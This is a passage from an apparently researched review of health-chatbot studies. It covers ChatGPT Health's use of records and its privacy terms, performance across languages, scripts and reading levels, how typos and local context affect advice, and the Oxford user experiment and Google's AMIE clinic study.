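The increase of 13 to 17 percentage points in the high-risk rate therefore combines, in unknown proportions, cases where ChatGPT lacked relevant facts and cases where it had them but didn't use them. The increase is a useful measure of how often advice doesn't suit the person, but it can't show how often ChatGPT failed to use facts it had.

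The context-blind round contains better evidence of ignored facts. In one conversation, ChatGPT gave a pregnant user specific doses of medicines without advising her to consult anyone. In another, it offered to calculate calories and manage weight gain for a severely malnourished user with a body mass index of 15, and didn't recommend seeing a doctor. This round had no profiles, so the pregnancy and the malnutrition must have come up in the conversations, where the model had access to them. ChatGPT failed to refer the user to a professional or played down the urgency of the problem in 56 of the 128 high-risk conversations.

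The replies came from models between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.2, all older than the GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 models that ChatGPT was using by July 2026. Newer models did not have lower high-risk rates overall. These are the percentages without a profile for the oldest model and the two newest:

| Country | GPT-3.5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 10.9 | 28.9 | 13.8 |
| Brazil | 6.2 | 34.6 | 29.7 |
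| Nigeria | 4.6 | 30.4 | 10.0 |
| Pakistan | 22.2 | 37.1 | 23.7 |

Rates were lower for GPT-5.2 than for GPT-5.1 in all four countries, but the GPT-5.2 rates are rough estimates from only 30 to 282 conversations per country. The rise up to GPT-5.1 doesn't prove that the advice got worse. People may have trusted newer models with more serious problems or talked to them for longer, which gives more chances for a bad reply when only the worst one in each conversation counts. The rate also rose, from 19.0% to 27.8%, among 240 people who had asked both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 about their health, so that increase can't be due to different people asking, though they may have asked different questions. The study doesn't break down by model how much the profiles changed the ratings.

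### Memory and connected medical records

If the man who wants to fast has memory switched on, ChatGPT may have saved a note about his insulin. *Safe for Whom?* didn't test memory features and included its five added facts in the question. But its results suggest that the right facts make advice safer but not fully suitable.

OpenAI now also lets users connect their medical records to ChatGPT. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (7 January 2026) announced a separate area for health questions. At first, health chats, files and memories stayed apart from the rest of ChatGPT, according to the company's help page. But OpenAI found that people with access held more than 70% of their health conversations elsewhere in the app. So when it launched Health in ChatGPT in the US on 23 July, it let ChatGPT use the connected information in any conversation. For example, a food allergy can now influence a restaurant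 recommendation.

Users can connect records from supported US hospital systems and two healthcare companies, One Medical and Function Health, as well as activity and sleep data from Apple Health. They can also correct their lists of conditions and medicines, or add their family history. In November, OpenAI began extending the product to Android, desktop computers and its personal agents, called dots. The product can also send unprompted updates, such as when a new record arrives or the user's health data shows a new trend.

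If the man asking about fasting connects his prescriptions, he might get a warning about insulin that he would otherwise miss. But OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT* says only that ChatGPT "may use" connected data when it is relevant and the user allows it. If ChatGPT doesn't use the data, the user can add "@Health" to the message, but this helps only those who notice that the chatbot hasn't looked at their records.

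Austria (2026), in *If AI Reads Your Medical Record, It Should Show Its Work*, objects that chatbots' personalised answers don't show which records they used. Austria, a former emergency and critical care nurse who now teaches health data privacy, wants every such answer to list the health systems and dates it covers and any categories the patient has excluded. Without this list, an answer based on one laboratory result can look as complete as one based on the whole record.

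Incomplete records could make advice worse than having no records at all. Suppose the woman who takes warfarin got her prescription from a clinic whose records she hasn't connected to ChatGPT. ChatGPT would find a list of medicines without a blood thinner, and might approve ibuprofen when it would otherwise have asked what she takes. An old record can cause the opposite error, leading ChatGPT to warn against a combination of medicines that the patient no longer takes.

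The system could also mistakenly apply the user's health records to questions about a relative. OpenAI intends the connected records to be the user's own, and recommends asking about anyone else in a separate account, or in a project with its own memory and uploaded files. A mother asking about her feverish child at night is unlikely to think of that.

OpenAI reports that physicians tested the product extensively with connected data before release, but it gives no results. The triage test of ChatGPT Health used written cases, so it doesn't measure the effect of a user's own records. The second experiment in *Safe for Whom?* comes closer to measuring this, but its added facts were all correct and chosen for their relevance. A medical record also contains old diagnoses and normal results that are irrelevant to the user's question. MedQA-Followup showed that misleading search results can draw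 a model away from the right answer even when their text is medically accurate, so more information won't always help. Researchers could measure the benefit of records directly by asking the same questions with complete records, outdated records and no records.

### The privacy cost

The case for sharing health information with a chatbot is that many people have no better source of personal advice. Robert Wachter, a medical technology expert at the University of California, San Francisco, says in PBS's *5 things you should consider before asking an AI chatbot* that "the alternative often is nothing, or the patient winging it". But Danielle Bitterman, a cancer doctor who researches medical AI at Mass General Brigham, advises people in Smithsonian Magazine's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Health Can Understand Users' Medical Data* to assume that anything they upload "will no longer be private".

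OpenAI encrypts the connected data and doesn't use the synced records themselves to train its models or target advertising. If a user disconnects an account, the company deletes the synced data within 30 days, but anything from the records that has appeared in a conversation stays there until the user deletes the conversation. ChatGPT doesn't create memories directly from the records, but it can create them from a conversation about the records.

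Two of OpenAI's privacy terms have become less protective since the launch. In July, the company promised not to train its models on conversations that used connected data, whatever the user's settings, and that promise was still on its help page in early November. But OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), dated 19 November, allows the company to use these conversations, and content derived from the data, to improve its models unless the user's settings prevent it. People who object have to make sure "Improve the model for everyone" is switched off.

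The default permissions also changed. At launch, ChatGPT asked by default before using connected data in a reply. Since September, new connections have followed the user's general setting for plugins, which defaults to "Allow low-risk actions". As a result, many people probably no longer get a prompt each time ChatGPT reads their records.

American users also have less legal protection than they might expect. HIPAA, the US law that protects patient information, applies to healthcare providers, insurers and companies that handle data for them, but generally not to consumer products like Health in ChatGPT. OpenAI sells separate versions for hospitals and clinicians that support HIPAA compliance.

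Austria gives two examples of why a company's promises may not be enough. GoodRx, a telemedicine company, assured customers that it wouldn't share their health information with advertising platforms, then agreed to pay $1.5 million in 2023 after doing so. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, its customers' genetic data became an asset in the sale. OpenAI says it does not sell users' personal data, but its notice allows it to disclose the data as part of a business transaction.

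Patients could reduce the risk by sharing only part of their record, but according to Austria, they can't easily share a cholesterol test while withholding psychiatric records from the same source. Withholding those records would also remove facts that can matter for safety. In the four-country study, the risk in conversations about emotional wellbeing rose by 14 to 24 percentage points once the judge knew the user's history, the second-largest increase. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest profiles that stay on the user's device, expire or remain under the user's control.

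## Do chatbots adjust to a person's language, reading level and country?

Even without a connected medical record, every message shows what language the user writes in and how plainly they write. Messages often don't show the user's country, which can determine which emergency number to call, which medicines are sold and when screening starts. To test whether chatbots adjust, researchers keep the medical question the same and change the language, wording or setting.

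### The same question in another language

Early results were poor. Jin, Chandra and colleagues (2023), in *Better to Ask in English*, put 2,070 health questions to GPT-3.5 in four languages. GPT-3.5 also compared its own answers with those of experts. These are the combined results for the three sets of questions:

| Language | More complete and appropriate than the expert's answer | Contradicted the expert's answer |
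|---|---|---|
| English | 89.7% | 0.5% |
| Spanish | 79.8% | 1.4% |
| Chinese | 77.2% | 3.2% |
| Hindi | 54.3% | 5.4% |

Jin and colleagues measured consistency within each language by asking each question ten times. The ten answers were less similar to each other than the English ones were, by up to 9.1% in Spanish, 28.3% in Chinese and 50.5% in Hindi. The size of the gaps in the table is uncertain because GPT-3.5 may be a poor judge in languages it handles badly, and only one expert checked its judgments in Hindi.

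*Do LLMs Provide Consistent Answers to Health-Related Questions across Languages?* (2025) compared answers in English, German, Turkish and Chinese. The summaries mostly agreed, but other parts of the replies often didn't.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* (Sharma, Khadka and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test with real users, which took place in Nepal between October 2023 and February 2024. The researchers recruited 9,035 people to question GPT-3.5, with or without retrieval from Nepali health materials. Specialists marked the replies to 14,132 questions and judged 62.1% accurate, but only 35.1% "proper", meaning accurate, complete, in the right language and free of other faults. About one in ten questions was asked in Nepali but answered in English, and 7.5% of replies mixed languages.

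The 35.1% figure is harsh on the model because the researchers capped the length of its replies, which cut off 65% of them mid-sentence. These cutoffs probably explain many of the 74.0% of replies that lacked necessary information.

Sharma and colleagues also reran 100 of the questions on GPT-4. Accuracy rose from 26% with GPT-3.5 to 50%, and the number of proper replies rose from one to 12. The 100 questions were supposedly a random sample, but GPT-3.5 did so much worse on them than on the full set that either the questions were harder or the marking was stricter, so the improvement is more informative than either score. Of GPT-4's 21 inaccurate replies, 17 were in Nepali typed in Roman letters. It did better when it answered the same kind of question in Devanagari, the usual script for Nepali.

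Current commercial models have closed most of the gap between English and other languages, at least on single questions. *HealMed* (HealMed Research Team, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,000 medical items in nine languages, with two medical experts checking every translation. On items with fixed answers, average accuracy was 2 to 4 percentage points lower in German, Spanish and Portuguese than in English, and about 6 points lower in Japanese, Chinese and Thai. It was 15.4 points lower in Swahili and 28.9 points lower in Zulu.

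Most of that loss came from openly available and specialised medical models. The five commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, got 79% to 84% of the items right in Thai, Swahili and Zulu, only 1.9 to 5.5 points below their average in the other six languages. None of the other nine models got more than 60% right in those three languages. Medical training didn't prevent the problem, as the three specialised models dropped by 13.6 to 20.8 points. A health service that wants to run an open model on its own computers would therefore need to test it in patients' languages first.

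Ten of the models often used faulty medical terms (64.2% of replies in Zulu) or switched to another language (30.9%) when writing open-ended answers. GPT-5.4 scored about the same in both groups of languages. However, an LLM judge gave these scores, and the team compared it with medical experts only in Chinese, Japanese and Thai. Agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.77 in Thai but 0.11 in Japanese, so the judge's scores in Swahili and Zulu may be unreliable.

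In *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.68 in Swahili and 0.44 in English on the same 30 HealthBench conversations. GPT-5.5 marked the English replies and human experts marked the rest, so the English score was probably lower because GPT-5.5 marked more strictly.

### Indian languages in Roman letters

A model can also do well in a language but badly with the way people type it. Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Script Gap*, studied 3,153 WhatsApp messages to an Indian maternal health organisation. More than 80% of the Hindi messages were in Roman letters. Models had to classify each message as an emergency, not an emergency, or too vague to tell. The table shows the averages for the four best models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, across five Indian languages and Nepali:

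| Result | Native script | Roman letters |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency recognised | 66.8% | 65.4% |
| Emergency classified as not an emergency | 21.2% | 15.3% |
| Non-emergency recognised | 83.4% | 67.4% |
| Non-emergency classified as too vague | 12.8% | 25.2% |
| Non-emergency classified as an emergency | 3.8% | 7.4% |

The main effect of Roman letters was to make the models less certain. They labelled twice as many harmless messages too vague and raised twice as many false alarms, but they were also less likely to dismiss an emergency. In a real conversation, a model could respond to a vague message with a question, which would take the user some time. The main danger is that the models missed about a third of the emergencies in both scripts.

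Different people wrote the messages in the two scripts, so Khullar and colleagues also had GPT-4o translate 453 HealthBench prompts into each. Scores were still 5.4 points lower on average with Roman letters. A fairly simple remedy is to have the model convert Roman-letter messages into their native script first. This raised GPT-4o's triage score (F1) on the real messages from 75.9 to 80.1, slightly above the 78.5 it scored on messages people had written in that script.

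### Reading level

The usual measure of how hard a text is to read is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which corresponds to a year of American schooling:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

"Take one tablet with food twice a day" has eight words and nine syllables. Its reading grade is 0.39 × 8 + 11.8 × 9/8 − 15.59, or 0.8, so a child in the first year of school should be able to read it. "Administer one tablet orally twice daily with meals" also has eight words, but 15 syllables, which raises the grade to 9.7.

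The formula uses syllable counts and sentence length but not meaning, so the scrambled sentence "Day a twice food with tablet one take" also gets a grade of 0.8. "Stent" counts as easier than "medicine" because it has one syllable, although far more people know what medicine is. A chatbot could therefore lower its grade by splitting its sentences into shorter ones without making the advice any clearer.

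Chatbots tend to write above their readers' reading level. Health authorities commonly recommend a reading level between grades 6 and 8 for public materials. In *The Biased Oracle* (2025), GPT and Claude exceeded that range when they explained diagnoses. Claude adapted more than GPT to the patient's education, writing at about grade 6.8 for people who had not gone beyond high school. *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026) found that physicians' written answers to one set of medical questions averaged grade 11.5, and that GPT-5 and Claude wrote even more complex answers unless instructed otherwise.

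A chatbot that simplifies its answers may leave out too much. In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 low-risk health questions in English and Chinese, each in technical and plain wording and in a formal and a colloquial style, and put them to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. An LLM judge rated how much useful information each reply left out, on a scale from 1 to 5 (worst).

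All five models left out more when the question was worded plainly, but the average difference was only 0.12 points. Medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 replies. Four of the five models gave more complete replies to Chinese questions than to English ones, the opposite of what the older studies would suggest.

It isn't clear that the plain-wording effect harmed anyone. The judge expected replies to cover things like biological mechanisms, and one of the 60 questions was about how bone-dissolving cells become active after menopause. Someone who asks about weak bones in everyday words might be better off without that detail. But the replies to plain questions also contained slightly fewer concrete next steps, which everyone needs.

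Xu and colleagues then instructed the models to keep the medical content the same and adapt only the wording. This reduced omissions by about 8% for Claude and 6% for Qwen3.6-Plus, but slightly increased them for DeepSeek V4 Pro. These averages combine technical and plain questions, so they don't show whether the gap between the two kinds of question narrowed.

Researchers have to test readers to find out whether simpler text helps. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues at Google randomly assigned 4,563 adults to read difficult texts in their original form, in a version simplified by Gemini, or in both. Readers then answered 44.3% of five-option multiple-choice questions correctly with the originals and 48.2% with the simplified versions. The gain was much larger, 14.6 percentage points, for excerpts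 from biomedical papers.

This is good evidence that a model can make medical text easier to understand, but the benefit for chatbot users is probably smaller. A chatbot's ordinary reply is already easier to understand than a scientific paper. Google also refined its simplification instructions over 824 rounds, while a user might only type "explain that more simply". Even with the simplified texts, readers got more than half of the questions wrong.

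### Typing errors and tone

The way a person writes can also affect what a model recommends. *The Medium is the Message*, a 2025 MIT study by Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, changed details in 208 patient cases that should have no medical significance. It added typing errors or extra spaces, removed capital letters, or made the patient sound uncertain or dramatic. GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and the medical model Palmyra-Med answered the original and altered versions.

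A model may change its advice even when it gets the same message twice, so the researchers subtracted this variation. The table shows the remaining effect, in percentage points, on whether the model advised patients to manage the problem themselves. The last column counts only switches to self-care that were wrong according to clinicians' assessments.

| Change to the message | Advice on self-care changed | Wrongly switched to self-care |
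|---|---|---|
| Dramatic language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| No capital letters | 6.0 | 4.6 |

The evidence is weakest for the effects of dramatic and uncertain language, because a small model, Llama 3 8B, rewrote those messages and could have altered a symptom. Simple text-editing rules made the other three changes, so those results are better evidence that the models reacted only to how the messages were written. Llama 3 8B also classified the advice in the replies, which adds some error to all the results.

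Overall accuracy on these messages didn't fall, so fewer mistakes of other kinds presumably offset the extra cases of too little care. In a separate test with 1,333 exam-style cases, which included simulated conversations, the models' diagnostic accuracy fell by about 7% after such changes. Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that the models are brittle, but not that each kind of typing error has a predictable effect. Human doctors may be steadier, since the team's follow-up work found that changes of style or tone didn't affect clinicians' judgement, according to Medical Economics' *Even a small typo can throw off AI medical advice*.

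All four models are now old. In Xu and colleagues' test, which used mostly newer models, a colloquial style made almost no difference to how complete the replies were. But their questions were all low-risk, so the test doesn't show whether style still influences a decision to send someone to hospital. Neither study tested dialects, but Gourabathina and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models associated African American English with stereotypes, so dialect might affect medical advice too.

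### Local health care

OpenAI has published the rates at which its models failed to adjust to "global health context":

| Model | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.7% |
| o4-mini | 10.3% |
| o1 | 7.1% |
| o3 | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 main | 5.3% |
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 0.5% |
| GPT-5 thinking | 0.0% |

The rates come from HealthBench Consensus Global Health, a subset of the HealthBench theme that tests whether advice suits the user's part of the world. Judging by its name, the subset uses criteria on which physicians agreed. The chart doesn't give the number of conversations or the countries they came from. The improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 thinking is large, but 0.0% means only that GPT-5 thinking met these criteria in these conversations. A reply could meet a general criterion about local resources and still name a medicine that pharmacies in the user's country don't sell.

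A more detailed test suggests that current models still get local facts wrong. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, adapted 79 HealthBench conversations and their marking criteria to Japanese health care, with physicians reviewing every change. They then gave the conversations to 18 models. The table shows scores out of 1 for the criteria that needed adapting to Japan, such as those about local medicines and guidelines, beside scores for all criteria about accuracy:

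| Model | Japan-specific criteria | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Average of all 18 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

On average, the Japan-specific criteria were a main weakness of the models, as Hisada and colleagues say, but the two Claude models did about as well on them as on accuracy in general. Their remaining mistakes therefore don't seem to come from particular gaps in knowledge about Japan.

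The study also shows that a test can fail to adjust to the country. In the Japanese version of a conversation originally from Brazil, a user has chest pain, and Claude Opus 5.5 correctly told the user to call 119 for an ambulance and not to drive. The reply scored 0.51 on criteria that were only translated, partly because they required a Brazilian emergency number, and 0.84 on the criteria for Japan. Of the 54 replies from the 18 models, none met the translated criterion about the emergency call, while 48 met the one for Japan.

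Such errors are easy to miss because they barely affect the totals. The average score was 0.42 with the translated test and 0.45 with the adapted one, and the models ranked in nearly the same order. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem. HealthBench's criteria penalised a chatbot's dietary advice to Indian women because the advice didn't match a list of fish sold in the United States.

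Medical guidelines differ between countries even when doctors have the same research to draw on. To decide who needs treatment for osteoporosis, for example, American guidelines combine bone density with a tool that uses about ten facts about the patient, while German-speaking countries use a tool with dozens more. A difference between a chatbot's answers in two languages may therefore not be a mistake, though most language tests treat it as one. Bui and colleagues asked 348 professionals whether answers should be the same in every language or follow the medical approach of the language's culture. Among medical professionals, 65% in Germany and 43% in the US preferred the same answer everywhere.

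The choice they were given was too coarse to settle the question, because only some health information depends on where the patient lives. Emergency numbers do, for example, but how a drug works does not. Language is also a poor guide to location. Almost everyone who writes in Japanese is in Japan, which makes *JHealthBench-L* an easy case, but a question in Spanish could come from Madrid, rural Mexico or Buenos Aires. A mother who writes in Spanish from Texas needs an answer in Spanish with an American emergency number. If the chatbot doesn't know where she is, it has to ask.

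## What happens when members of the public and patients use them?

Researchers have mostly tested health chatbots with prepared messages, exam questions or simulated patients. A real user has to decide what to tell the chatbot and what to do with its reply. In a randomised experiment at Oxford, people who used a chatbot were no better at choosing the right level of care than people who looked things up in their usual way, and they were worse at naming what might be wrong.

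### The Oxford experiment

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in Nature Medicine in February 2026, Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 UK adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant worked through one or two of ten medical scenarios, imagining that they were at home and had the problem themselves. One scenario describes a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema with friends. Others describe gallstones, pneumonia or a common cold. The scenarios include irrelevant details about the person's life, so participants had to pick out what mattered.

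Participants then chose one of five dispositions: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. They also named the medical conditions behind their choice. The three doctors who worked on the scenarios had agreed on the right disposition for each. Four other doctors had listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms, and an answer counted as correct if it named at least one of those conditions.

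The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. Command R+ searches the internet before it replies. People in the control group could use anything they would normally use at home. Most chose a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers between August and October 2024.

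### Where the right answer got lost

The researchers also gave the models the complete scenarios without any user. The table compares these results with what the models mentioned in conversations, in percentages of cases:

| Model | Named a relevant condition alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a user | Chose the right disposition alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7 | 65.7 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2 | 67.0 | 48.8 |
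| Command R+ | 90.8 | 73.2 | 55.5 |

On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. In conversations with users, they mentioned one in only 66–73%, and users then named one in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers. Out of 100 conversations, the model therefore made no relevant suggestion in about 31. In at least another 34, it made one, but the user's final answer included no relevant condition.

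Users had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were on the doctors' list. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did little better than they would have by picking at random from the models' suggestions.

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). The control group was also more likely to name one of the serious "red flag" conditions, by a factor of 1.57. Even so, the odds imply that fewer than half of its answers included a relevant condition. Some participants may have understood the advice without repeating the name of a disease. Both groups answered the same question, but it may have favoured people who used a search engine, since health websites often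 have a separate page for each disease with its name at the top.

The groups hardly differed in their choice of disposition, which matters more for a patient's safety. Users of each model chose correctly in fewer than 44.2% of cases, and the rate across all groups was 43.0%, compared with 20% for random guessing. With 600 answers per group, a benefit of ten percentage points would very probably have shown up. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

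*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (July 2026), which argues against letting LLMs triage patients on their own, cites this experiment and concludes that the models do not lack medical knowledge. That conclusion is probably right about naming conditions, but it fits dispositions less well. The models chose the right disposition in only 56.3% of cases when they were given the whole scenario with no user involved.

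Participants who had used GPT-4o were nevertheless more likely than the control group to say they would recommend LLMs to friends and family for medical purposes, so a satisfaction questionnaire would not have revealed the problem.

### What went wrong in the conversations

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the 1,800 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model had asked.

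One participant with the gallstones scenario didn't tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which could have pointed to gallstones. Several asked narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited the possible answers. Another participant deliberately held back information to check the model's suggestions against it.

The models also made mistakes that had little to do with missing facts. In two conversations, the model began with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones after the user supplied more detail. In two others, it focused on a side detail ("pre-eclampsia", a complication of pregnancy, in one and "Saudi Arabia" in the other) instead of the main problem. In another, it recommended calling both an incomplete American phone number and "Triple Zero", the Australian emergency number, although all the participants lived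 in the UK.

Two participants had the headache scenario, which describes a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed on the surface of the brain. Both told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues present this as an extreme case of inconsistent replies to similar messages. Chance may have played a part, but only the participant who got the right advice had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, a typical sign of this kind of bleed.

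The advice to lie down was dangerous even without that fact, because the same three symptoms can mean meningitis, which is also an emergency. Those symptoms were enough reason for GPT-4o to tell the person to go to hospital. If more detail was needed, it could have asked how the headache started.

Some users corrected a conversation that had gone wrong. In the scenario about renal colic, the pain caused by a kidney stone, Llama 3 first misinterpreted the symptoms, but the user redirected it and reached the right conclusion.

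Thirty conversations are enough to identify the kinds of problems, but too few to estimate precisely how often they occur. The true share of incomplete first messages could be from about 36% to 70%.

### The user's part and the chatbot's part

Users contribute to the failure when their first message is incomplete, but a doctor would ask for the missing information, and the chatbot is responsible for not doing so.

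Responsibility for what happened after the model's suggestions is harder to divide. The user made the final choice, but the model was better at the task than most users and did not make clear which of its two or three suggestions was important.

Giving the models more complete information might not have been enough to give chatbot users an advantage. Users named a relevant condition at most about half as often as the models mentioned one. If the models had mentioned one in 95% of conversations, as they did with the full scenario, and users had still picked it up at the same rate, about 47% of users' answers would have included one, roughly the same as in the control group. This estimate is rough because a model with all the facts might also have answered more clearly.

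In *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, Flashman (2026), chief digital officer of the British organisation Patient Safety Learning, asks whether the NHS should help patients use commercial chatbots more safely, although it has no obvious mandate to do so. Training could discourage narrow questions and remind people to mention their medicines and past illnesses. It could hardly teach them which detail matters for every symptom, so the chatbot would still have to ask about it.

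### Exam questions and simulated patients as substitutes

Experiments with over a thousand people are slow and expensive, so Bean and colleagues checked whether two cheaper tests would have predicted their results.

The first used 236 MedQA exam questions that mentioned conditions relevant to the scenarios. In all 30 combinations of model and scenario, the model's exam score was higher than its users' score for naming conditions, and in 26 it was also higher than their score for dispositions. In several cases a model got more than 80% of the exam questions right while fewer than 20% of its users' answers were correct. The exam scores were largely uncorrelated with the users' results, so a model that did well on questions about pneumonia, for example, would not necessarily help someone given the pneumonia scenario.

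Some of the exam scores are imprecise, which makes a correlation harder to detect. The tinnitus scenario had only six questions, so a single answer changes its score by 17 points. The experiment also included only three models, so it provides little evidence about whether users would do better with a model that has much higher exam scores overall.

In the second test, GPT-4o replaced the participants. It was instructed to play a patient with no medical knowledge, describe the symptoms in everyday words and answer the same two questions with the help of one of the three models. There were ten conversations for each model in each scenario, or 300 in all.

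| Result | Model alone | With simulated patients | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant condition named | 94.9% | 60.7% | Under 34.5% |
| Right disposition chosen | 56.3% | 57.3% | Under 44.2% |

The simulated patients reproduced part of the loss in naming conditions but none of the loss in choosing dispositions. Their answers also varied much less than people's. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten simulated patients chose the right disposition or none did. GPT-4o played every patient with the same instructions, so ten simulated patients were more like one person repeating the conversation ten times.

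Simulated patients didn't reliably identify the difficult scenarios either. When they scored ten points higher on one scenario than on another, people scored only two to three points higher in choosing a disposition. The two groups' scores for naming conditions were unrelated. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model, but a useful substitute for people should have matched their scores much more closely.

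Several of the tests described earlier, including *AIPatient Arena* and *MedRoundsQA*, also used language models to play the patients. These tests can still compare how different models question the same simulated patient, but a good score doesn't mean that real patients would give the model the same information or act on its advice. More varied instructions or a newer model might produce more realistic patients than the single prompt used here.

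### Would people do better with current models?

All three models are from 2024, and none was a reasoning model, which works through a problem before replying. Current models are better at asking for missing information, so they would probably make a relevant suggestion in more conversations. It is harder to predict whether users would recognise the right suggestion and act on it. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether this would help real users.

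Answering the question requires repeating the experiment with current models. The July paper on triage and Flashman's article from late November 2026 both still base their arguments on the original results.

Another objection is that the participants weren't ill. They had no pain to describe and little reason to worry about a wrong answer, and they received £2.25 for taking part. They also couldn't answer questions that the scenario didn't cover. A real patient would probably put in more effort, but might also be frightened or fail to notice a symptom that the scenario spelled out. These differences make the absolute scores uncertain, but they matter less for the comparison with the control group, which worked from the same scenarios.

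The low scores for dispositions may also be partly due to the difficulty of the task. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* cites a review in which laypeople's triage accuracy ranged from 47% to 62% in four earlier studies. That is somewhat higher than the 43% in the Oxford experiment, but the studies used different cases.

### Google's clinic study

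Patients got on much better with a chatbot in a clinic in Boston, under very different conditions. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE, Google's research system, between April and November 2025. The patients had real symptoms and had already booked an urgent appointment with a primary care provider. Up to five days beforehand, AMIE interviewed them by text and presented possible diagnoses to discuss at the appointment. The provider then received the transcript and a summary.

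AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first 50 conversations. The researchers then switched to Gemini 2.5 Flash because the replies had become too slow. The study first appeared as a preprint in March 2026, and Google announced its publication in The Lancet on 8 October (Schaekermann (2026), in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*).

A physician watched each conversation live through screen sharing and had to stop it if anyone was at immediate risk of harm, the AI caused the patient significant distress, the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or the patient asked to end it. Of the 114 patients who started a conversation, 100 finished it, and 98 of those also attended their appointment.

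No physician had to stop a conversation, but a few corrected or added something. The preprint describes three such cases. One physician asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE when it described a past operation as upcoming. *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), a Live Well News article on the published study, reports that physicians made corrections or additions in up to six conversations.

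None of the 100 conversations was stopped, which is reassuring, but that result is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, a chatbot would cause many serious problems if millions of people used it without supervision.

### What the patients and doctors reported

Patients' attitudes towards AI became more positive after the conversation and were still more positive after the appointment. Most gave AMIE good ratings for politeness, listening and explaining, and most would be happy to use it again. In interviews, patients praised its plain language and said it helped them organise their thoughts. However, fewer than half felt that it would keep their information confidential or that it was honest and trustworthy. Physicians who read the transcripts rated AMIE higher than the patients did on all four criteria both groups assessed, including empathy, so expert ratings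 can't replace those of patients.

The providers returned surveys for 60 visits. In 16, they hadn't had a chance to read the transcript or summary. In the other 44, they found the material helpful in 33 and somewhat harmful in one, and thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did in 57%. In interviews, some compared AMIE's summaries to the work of a third-year medical student and said they could spend more of the visit checking and discussing information instead of collecting it.

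AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis, or something very close to it, in 88 of the 98 cases. The match was among the first three in 73 cases and at the top in 55. Three doctors determined the final diagnoses from the patients' records eight weeks later. In 52 cases, no test had confirmed the diagnosis, and the provider who made it may have read AMIE's suggestions first, which would make agreement more likely. But AMIE's accuracy was also high in the 46 cases with a confirming test, so its influence on providers can't explain the whole result.

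Physicians also compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of the providers, without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in overall diagnostic quality or in the safety of the plans, but rated the providers' plans as more practical and cost-effective. Unlike AMIE, the providers could examine the patient and read the medical record, and they often had AMIE's summary as well.

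AMIE was also good at taking histories. The physicians judged its questions about past medical history inadequate in only two of the 98 conversations, whereas GPT-5.5 usually left the subject out in *AIPatient Arena*. The tests aren't directly comparable, because the patients in Boston had one main complaint each and weren't in intensive care, and the physicians could excuse an omission, as they did for family history in 43 cases. But the contrast suggests that the very high omission rates in *AIPatient Arena* don't apply to every medical conversation.

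The study's main weakness is that it had no comparison group. Every patient talked to AMIE, so the study can't show whether the appointments went better than they would have without AMIE. Patients might have been just as pleased with a well-designed questionnaire or a conversation with a nurse. They also knew a physician was watching, which may have affected their behaviour and ratings.

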